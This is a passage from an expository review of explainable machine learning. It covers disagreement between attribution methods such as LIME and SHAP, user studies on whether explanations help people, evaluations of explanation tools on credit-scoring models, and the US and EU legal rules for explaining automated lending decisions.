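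The other 12% or so of each prediction passes through the residual, outside the concepts. When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, its accuracy on a test of common sense fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a model may need the residual to learn well and rely on it less afterward.

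The biggest gap is that the 32 transformer layers below the concept layer are as opaque as those of an ordinary model. For the prompt about the state containing Dallas, the concept layer might show that a Texas concept raised the score of "Austin". It couldn't show how the network got from "Dallas" to Texas, which researchers would still have to trace as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Madsen and colleagues guarantee answers only to particular questions about an output, such as how much each concept added to a token's score, and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

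## How people and institutions use explanations

People use explanations to repair models, to decide whether to trust a prediction, and to challenge decisions such as a refused loan. Even an accurate explanation may help with none of these. Users often get several explanations and can't tell which is accurate.

### Data scientists with conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

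Nearly all the interviewees (24) thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. For example, one method might rank an applicant's features as income (+), history (+) and age (−), and another as income (+), age (+) and history (+). The two methods agree on the top three features but differ on the order of the last two and on the sign of age.

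| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features with the same rank | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same rank and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
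| Rank correlation | Correlation between the rankings of chosen features | 0.5 |

They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On a small neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. A few pairs, such as gradients and SmoothGrad, agreed closely, as expected from the proof that the methods fit different neighborhoods of the input. Disagreement was worse on text. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods had the same word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 ranks.

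On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the parts they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each photograph, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Two methods can agree much more easily on the order of a few large regions than on the order of many thousands of pixels.

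Chance also affects these numbers. The data on defendants had seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of their entries on average, just below the 75% that Krishna and colleagues use as the threshold for serious disagreement. Two random rankings of seven features have the same feature at a given rank one time in seven. For the paper's other main table of data, which had 20 features, the figure is one time in 20. The researchers acknowledge that the larger number of possible rankings may explain why the methods disagreed more on that table.

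### Disagreement and model complexity

The explanation methods disagreed at least as much about the neural networks as about logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Krishna and colleagues therefore suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity.

We can learn very little about model size from this comparison, because both models were small. Going by its layer sizes, the network for defendants had about 10,600 parameters, and the logistic regression had eight. Even the smallest language model in the experiments on LIME had 22 million. The more relevant difference is that the logistic regression is linear apart from its last step and the network isn't. In a logistic regression, the slopes for the different features keep the same proportions everywhere, so gradients and SmoothGrad must rank the features identically. The two methods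 can rank features differently only if the model curves in a more complicated way.

The extra complexity didn't improve predictions either. The network was right for 73% of defendants and the logistic regression for 75%. Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the number of inputs matters by training networks on tables with 7 to 128 features. Disagreement didn't change drastically, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest table.

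### How data scientists choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations of the network's predictions about defendants to 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one of the two explanations or answer that it depended. They answered that it depended in 38% of cases. They picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the options, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

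Most of their reasons did not concern whether the explanation was right about this network. About a third cited the general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. People who choose by intuition choose the explanation they find more plausible. If the network did rely on a defendant's race, someone who found that hard to believe would reject the explanation that revealed it.

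Fourteen participants said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper combines the first two groups, 12 people, as 86% of respondents. Using a measure doesn't necessarily settle the matter either, since such measures can conflict with each other.

### Whether seeing the mechanism helps people use a model

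*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers set up the task so that its predictions were the same for nearly every apartment. Any difference in behavior therefore came from how they presented the model.

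In the first experiment, participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

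Participants who saw the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes, probably because the coefficients distracted them from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

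The coefficients describe completely and exactly how a linear model computes its output. So these participants had the kind of explanation that critics of input-output methods ask for, and it helped them predict the model's output but not judge the model. They were laypeople doing a short task, though, and an engineer looking for a fault would probably study the coefficients more carefully.

The experiments also support one part of Sarkar's argument, that people can absorb only a limited amount of information. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight coefficients did worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. "Complexity" here means the number of inputs and coefficients on the screen, which a designer can reduce without changing the number of parameters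 in the model.

### Whether faithful explanations are useful ones

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured an explanation's usefulness by how well it taught people to predict a model's answers. The 1,150 participants studied images with a network's answers, and most also saw heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers to new images. The researchers left out the maps at this stage because a map could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the network works.

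In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a network often confused two species of fox. Each score below is participants' accuracy with maps divided by their accuracy without them, averaged over three sessions. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

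| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no explanations. No method made a significant difference on foxes. The best method also changed with the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods on huskies and wolves but among the most useful on leaves.

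Colin and colleagues compared these scores with a common removal test of faithfulness and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods that did best on the removal test were the least useful to people. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because removal tests have known flaws and may measure it poorly, and a faithful map can still be hard to read.

The researchers' explanation for the foxes is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. People easily notice snow behind a wolf once a map highlights it. But if the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, people still don't know whether the ears' shape, color or size made the difference. Maps were also less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation. That evidence comes from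 only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, including the network used.

### Explanation tools on credit models

American law requires lenders to give reasons to people they turn down, which gives lenders a practical test of an explanation. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, to evaluate tools for this purpose. They tested commercial tools from several technology companies and added open-source versions of LIME and SHAP.

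The simple models were a logistic regression and a small neural network that used only some of the information in a credit report. The complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used hundreds of features. For each of 3,000 rejected applicants, every tool picked four features as the main causes of the rejection.

Blattner and Spiess checked these choices in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four features. If those features explain the rejection, the model should usually reject the second applicant too. Second, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favor where possible, and recorded the change in the predicted probability of default.

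| Features chosen by | Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | Similar applicants accepted, complex models | Change in default risk, logistic regression | Change in default risk, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive scores | 9% | 4% | −7 points | −4 points |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | −12 points | +1 point |
| Chance | 27% | 33% | +1 point | 0 points |

Greater complexity hurt the LIME tools far more than the SHAP tools. The LIME tools beat SHAP on the second check for the logistic regression but were hardly better than chance on the complex models. The SHAP tools did well on both kinds of model, although altering the four features they picked changed the complex models' predictions less. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME does well on logistic regression because LIME fits a straight line.

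Part of LIME's failure may come from a simpler mistake in ranking features. Two of the three LIME tools ranked them by the absolute size of their scores, so they could give a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. Two other SHAP tools also ranked by absolute size, and with them 15–24% of the similar applicants were accepted on the complex models, compared with at most 6% for the SHAP tools in the table. But the method seems to matter too, since even with the best LIME tool 20% of the similar applicants were accepted.

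Nobody knows the true reasons for these rejections, so Blattner and Spiess could compare the tools only with one another and with random or closely correlated features. A tool can also score well on the first check by identifying features that are merely correlated with those the model uses.

The tools agreed less on the complex models. Two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 of their four features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of this to the complex models' more detailed features. A simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools can pick different ones. Grouping related features reduced the disagreement, but their conclusion that it removes most of it seems too optimistic. Grouping by the kind of information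 raised the overlap on complex models only from 1.8 to about 2.3. The overlap reached 3.1 when they used just four broad categories of loan, but with so few categories, tools can easily agree by coincidence.

### Paths to approval

A reason for a rejection doesn't necessarily tell the applicant how to get approved. Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find a realistic set of changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year.

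| | Logistic regression | Small neural network | XGBoost | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes proposed | 7–8 | 7–8 | 62 | 137 |
| Applicants approved after the changes | 80% | 66% | 36% | 27% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that explanations get worse as models become more complex, if complexity means the number of inputs. With hundreds of features, each contributed so little that the tools rarely found a short list that was enough.

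Smaller sets of changes may exist, since most of the companies used approximate searches, and the smallest set is hard to find when the model is a neural network. The test also treats features as more independent than they are. Paying off a credit card changes many entries in a credit report at once, so a few changes in behavior could produce 60 changes to the data. Blattner and Spiess warn against reading the result as an argument against complex models. They think reliable advice would require knowing how the features causally affect one another, which neither the model nor its explanation can provide.

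Explanations were also of limited use for making the models fairer. Some companies identified the features that contributed most to differences between racial or other protected groups and recommended dropping a few of them. Dropping them hardly reduced the differences and made the predictions significantly worse. Automated searches that included fairness as a goal when building the model found much better compromises between fairness and accuracy. Correctly identifying what drives a disparity may therefore not help much in removing it, partly because other correlated features can take the place of the dropped ones.

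### What American lenders must explain

Blattner and Spiess describe the American rules as they stood in 2023. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send rejected applicants a notice. The notice must give the relevant facts but need not give the decision rules, and regulators discourage listing more than four reasons. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* adds that the notice must name a specific input feature but need not state how or why it contributed.

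These rules require an account of only a small part of behavior. They don't settle which behavior, because lenders may compare the applicant either with the average of all applicants or with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

The main reason given for a rejection can depend on whom the applicant is compared with, even when the model is simple and the arithmetic is exact. Suppose a bank gives one point for every $10,000 of income and one for every year of credit history, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two years of history has 6 points. Compared with the average applicant, who earns $50,000 and has six years of history, this applicant loses one point on income and four on history. Compared with people who barely pass, who earn $70,000 and have three years of history, the applicant loses three points on income and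 one on history. The bank could truthfully give either a short history or a low income as the main reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, has reminded lenders that they must "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that only approximate a complex model, but it didn't specify how. Lenders could use the checks that Blattner and Spiess designed, which would have identified the tools that did little better than chance.

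### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand under this rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

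Parts of the ruling seem to require an explanation of the mechanism itself. The Court recognized a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in the decision, and said that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied". An expert for the Austrian court had thought that the firm should go further and disclose its mathematical formula.

The Court decided that the explanation has to let people understand which of their personal data the firm used and how. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For credit profiles like this one, the Court said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which describes the system's behavior rather than its mechanism.

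The words "actually applied" still rule out a plausible explanation of some other process. If the real assessment differed from the favorable score the woman received, the firm must explain how it reached the real one. The Court also held that a system's complexity doesn't release anyone from the duty to explain it. A company therefore can't use the size of its model as an excuse, even if Sarkar is right that larger models are harder to explain.

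The woman couldn't have checked the firm's account without more information, some of which the firm considered a trade secret. The Court ruled that the firm must show such material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the applicant may see. An authority could in principle examine the formula itself, even if the applicant gets only a short account of how the system behaves.

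Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

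It is unclear when people can start using this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says an amendment moved the obligations for systems of this kind from August 2, 2026 to December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in another chapter. The right may therefore already apply, although the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

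Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which an organization can give without examining the model's internals. A bank might explain that an automated score led it to refuse a loan, or that a loan officer saw the score and then decided. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, while the developer only has to supply the information needed for it. A bank that buys its credit model may have no access to the internals, so it would struggle to meet a requirement to explain how the model works.
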